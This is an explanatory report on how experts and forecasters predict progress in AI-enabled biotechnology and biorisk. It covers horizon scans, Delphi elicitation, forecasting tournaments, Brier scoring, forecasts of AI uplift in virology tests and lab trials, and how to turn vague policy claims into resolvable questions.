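| Method | What goes in | How organisers combine the answers | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon scan (a regular expert review that looks for early signs of important developments) | Publications and interviews | An author summarises them, and other experts comment on the draft | A written list of likely developments, usually without probabilities |
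| Structured expert elicitation | Numerical estimates with reasons, often over several rounds | A median or average, sometimes giving more weight to experts with a better record | An estimate with a range |
| Forecasting tournament | Probabilities for questions with a deadline | A median or weighted average of the crowd | A probability now and an accuracy score later |

### How expert elicitation works

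*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) defines expert elicitation as formal methods for turning expert judgement into probability estimates. The best-known is the Delphi method. Its core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous professor or change their minds.

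*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Suppose an organiser wants to know how likely Velmark's protein designers are to match the world's best by 2029. Each expert studies the evidence alone, then gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence in the range. Thinking about the extremes first helps reduce overconfidence. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them. Someone who said 70% when most people said 20% might explain that Velmark has just hired half of a leading foreign group. Finally, everyone gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser combines these.

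The choice of average can affect a group forecast more than the experts' discussion does. If five experts put the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The median is better if the fifth expert is careless, but it loses information if that expert knows something the others don't. Most of the studies below report medians.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's two scans

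The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) aims to publish a scan of AI and biology every six months. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* lists three sources for each scan: publications and company reports, about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group that comments on the draft. Teran interviewed experts in late 2025 for the winter scan, which came out in March 2026. The spring scan came out in May and covers interviews up to the beginning of April.

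The winter scan gives six fairly checkable expectations for the next 6 to 18 months, which means September 2026 to September 2027 if counted from publication.

| Winter expectation | Evidence by early December 2026 | Has it happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents work better with biological software and data | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind has a plugin that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources | Yes |
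| More automated laboratories use language models | Shanghai's AutoDNA, and an MGI subsidiary's cloud laboratory that takes orders from AI agents | Yes, but people still restock and maintain AutoDNA |
| New protein and genome language models produce working designs more often | RFD4-Proteina does much better than earlier tools, but it is a successor to RFdiffusion, not a language model | Unclear |
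| Wider use of tools that design protein binders | RFD4-Proteina is open source, and GPT-6 models can design binders | Probably, though nobody has counted the users |
| Closed-loop systems make, test and improve proteins or genomes | The iBioFAB biofoundry had already done this for two enzymes by 2025 | Yes, but before the scan came out |
| Commercial biology tools get better natural-language interfaces | OpenAI and Anthropic both sell life-science products built around a chatbot | Yes |

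The scan got four or five of its six expectations right, but these were mostly safe predictions that existing trends would continue. It attaches no probabilities or quantities to them, so one new automated laboratory would arguably satisfy the second expectation as well as fifty would. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran compares the scan to a weather forecast, but weather forecasts give a chance of rain and can be checked the next day.

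The winter scan's boldest expectations are for two to five years ahead, so they are not due until at least 2028. They include language models that match human experts at running biological workflows, and programming languages in which a researcher describes a biological function and AI designs an organism to perform it.

The spring scan is more cautious about laboratories but adds a lot about policy and private data. Teran concludes that the trajectory from the winter scan "continues largely as expected", but this is weak confirmation because she was judging her own forecasts and only a few months separated the two sets of interviews. The spring scan also reports a setback for the first expectation, as some experts had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more careful. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind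 with its plugin on April 16, about two weeks after the interviews ended, and Teran had to add a supplement on the April releases.

The spring scan predicts closer links between AI agents and laboratories, new protein and genome models, and language models that are better at biology over the next 6 to 18 months. AutoDNA and MGI's cloud laboratory fit the first prediction. Rising scores on BioMysteryBench show that the third has also come true. The scan says it is unclear whether a US Senate bill on screening DNA orders will advance, which is not a testable prediction.

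The scans are useful for recording what experts disagree about. In the winter interviews, some experts called genome language models revolutionary and others found them underwhelming. If the interviewers had asked each side to predict the next such model's score on a named test, they could have found out who was right.

### When AI matched the virologists

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities and under various safeguards.

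| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought that AI would not match the top team on VCT until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey and more than five years earlier than most participants expected.

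Much of the error probably came from misjudging what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Beating a top team is harder, but AI was already much closer to doing so than most participants realised. Showing them current scores before asking for a date might have improved their forecasts more than another round of discussion.

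Experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI met the condition in the second row, which it now has. But some months after the VCT result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the risk in 2028, and the median was still 0.3%. Many of the respondents were different, and the later definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but the comparison suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical breakthrough are a poor guide to what they will believe after it happens. Respondents to the later survey also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

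### A forecast with a known answer

The same 77 people also predicted the result of the trial that gave novices AI help in a real laboratory. They did so before anyone had announced the outcome:

| Group | Forecast success with internet only | Forecast success with AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
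| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 novices in that group should have succeeded. Only four did, a gap too large for chance to explain. Forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help people with laboratory work, though they had underestimated its performance on a written test.

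The virologists did worst, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, and this was a single trial.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also agreed much more closely on what the risk would be under different possible results of a future trial. Closer agreement does not make an estimate more accurate, because people who have seen the same trial and each other's answers may all move in the wrong direction.

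They now expect a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to produce a success rate of only 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. This could be an overcorrection, since the 2026 models give better advice.

### Scoring forecasts

Tournaments usually score a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

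Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better. Because the errors are squared, forecasters score best on average when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance will expect to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

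The largest published check of forecasts like these comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by the time it was published. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

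Both groups underestimated AI. On four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters gave them 10%. But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were right or fairly close on four of five tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity. Those forecasts covered a shorter period, which probably made them more accurate.

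### Why scoring takes so long

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test because each year provides very little information. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If none happens in 2028, their Brier scores for that year are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both close to the perfect score of zero. The chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic is 86% if the first forecaster is right and 47% if the second is, so even 50 years without one would favour the first by less than two to one.

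When a forecast will take too long to check, researchers can ask about earlier steps that resolve sooner, such as test scores or trial results. This works only if people who forecast the earlier steps well also forecast the later outcomes well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so researchers could not use the scores to decide whose estimates of those risks to believe. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

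Vague questions cause a different delay, because people argue about the answer after the deadline. Organisers can prevent this with precise wording, but then an event may narrowly miss the definition. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted in May and June 2026 when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released. Any forecaster who had expected tough government action within weeks was broadly right but got no credit.

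Organisations can also close before their questions resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, has ended after publishing 409 questions and scoring 298 of them. Some of its biotechnology questions have deadlines at the end of 2030, including whether government agencies will bring research on "mirror life" under special oversight. (Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life.) Someone else will have to score those forecasts, which will be possible only if the records have been kept.

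### Questions about particular countries

Scored forecasting questions about one country's AI-enabled biotechnology are hard to find, and the nearest examples concern companies or neighbouring fields. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will GenScript's Industrial Synthetic Biology segment report an operating profit* (2022) covered the first half of 2023 and drew 260 forecasts from 53 people. GenScript, which makes genes to order and has large operations in China, publishes the relevant figure in its accounts, so the question was easy to resolve. The answer is weak evidence of China's overall ability, because a company can lose money while its technology improves.

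A question about US–China cooperation has a published result. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) asked about papers in 2021 and named the database and the method for identifying AI papers. The crowd's final forecast was:

| Share with a Chinese co-author | Crowd's probability | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 15% | 4% | |
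| 15–17% | 21% | Yes |
| More than 17%, up to 19% | 44% | |
| More than 19%, up to 21% | 25% | |
| More than 21% | 6% | |

Adding up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome gives the crowd a score of 0.89, slightly worse than the 0.80 it would have got by giving each of the five options 20%. The crowd also does slightly worse than an even split on a version of the score that gives credit for near misses. One question is little evidence about the platform, but it shows that even a well-defined quantity can surprise a crowd of 106 people within about a year.

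RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi group with a crowd of forecasters on China's progress towards making its own advanced chipmaking machines. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), both groups identified similar factors, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. A similar comparison for automated biology laboratories would be useful.

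Some questions are precise but measure the wrong thing. The initiative wanted to estimate how many people in the world could cause a pandemic, so it asked about virology-related doctorates and early-stage funding for biotech companies. In February 2026, the crowd's most likely range for such funding in Europe over two years was $350 million to $500 million, with a probability of 45%. Even a perfect forecast would reveal almost nothing about dangerous skills, because most biotech start-ups don't work with pathogens.

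### How much weight expert judgement deserves

Experts can report changes that no database will show for a year or more. In the spring scan, Teran notes that after cuts to US research funding, some laboratories were continuing existing work but could not start anything new. Paper counts would not show this until the existing projects ended. Experts can also anticipate a break in a trend. Someone who had seen the new DNA sequencing machines in 2007 could have expected the collapse in costs that no trend line predicted. This advantage hardly shows up in the 2022 tournament, because many of its resolved questions concerned things that change slowly.

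But experts often learn from the same few sources. At a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one participant pointed out that the research shaping that year's policy had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports the remark. If everyone relies on the same old study, asking more people does not help much. For *n* experts whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

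σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 46 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.51σ². That is about as good as asking two experts whose errors are independent, and adding more experts could not reduce it below 0.5σ². Finding people with different information, such as equipment suppliers, laboratory technicians and researchers in other countries, would be better. NTI invites earlier participants back for each scan, which provides continuity but may preserve shared blind spots.

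Replacing people with AI models could make this problem worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* runs a simulated Delphi study with language models alongside its human one. The models are cheap to run and don't tire, but they are trained on much of the same text, so fifty copies may add little information beyond the first. Their accuracy is also in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared them with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the old human baseline is a real weakness.

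Too few questions have resolved to show yet who is best at forecasting AI-enabled biotechnology. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions from 2022 but worse on the laboratory trial. A panel that includes both seems the safest choice until there is a longer record.

### Turning a vague claim into a question

The leaders of the US biotechnology commission, NSCEB, wrote in 2025 that the United States was falling behind in key areas. Nobody can score this claim, because it gives no measure or date. "Falling behind" could also mean either that the country is already second or that its lead is shrinking. A version for protein design might be:

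*On December 31, 2028, will the downloadable protein-design model with the highest MotifBench score come from an organisation with its headquarters in China?*

The organiser should settle the likely disputes in advance:

- The score must appear in a public paper or report by the deadline and cover every problem in the version of MotifBench current when the question opens.
- Anyone must be able to download the model's weights, so that a judge can repeat the test.
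- For joint projects, the corresponding author's main institution determines the country.
- A tie between countries counts as "no".
- If the judge's result is more than two percentage points below the published score, the judge's result replaces it.

The question is much narrower than the original claim. It leaves out models that companies keep private, and because MotifBench is a computational test, a high score does not prove that the designs work in a laboratory. CSET's *Future Indices* describes this gap between what analysts can measure and what they want to measure, and suggests breaking a big question into several observable ones. For the commission's claim, an organiser could add one question about the share of large drug-licensing deals that go to Chinese companies and another about how many of ten unfamiliar molecules a Chinese and an American biofoundry can each make in 90 days.
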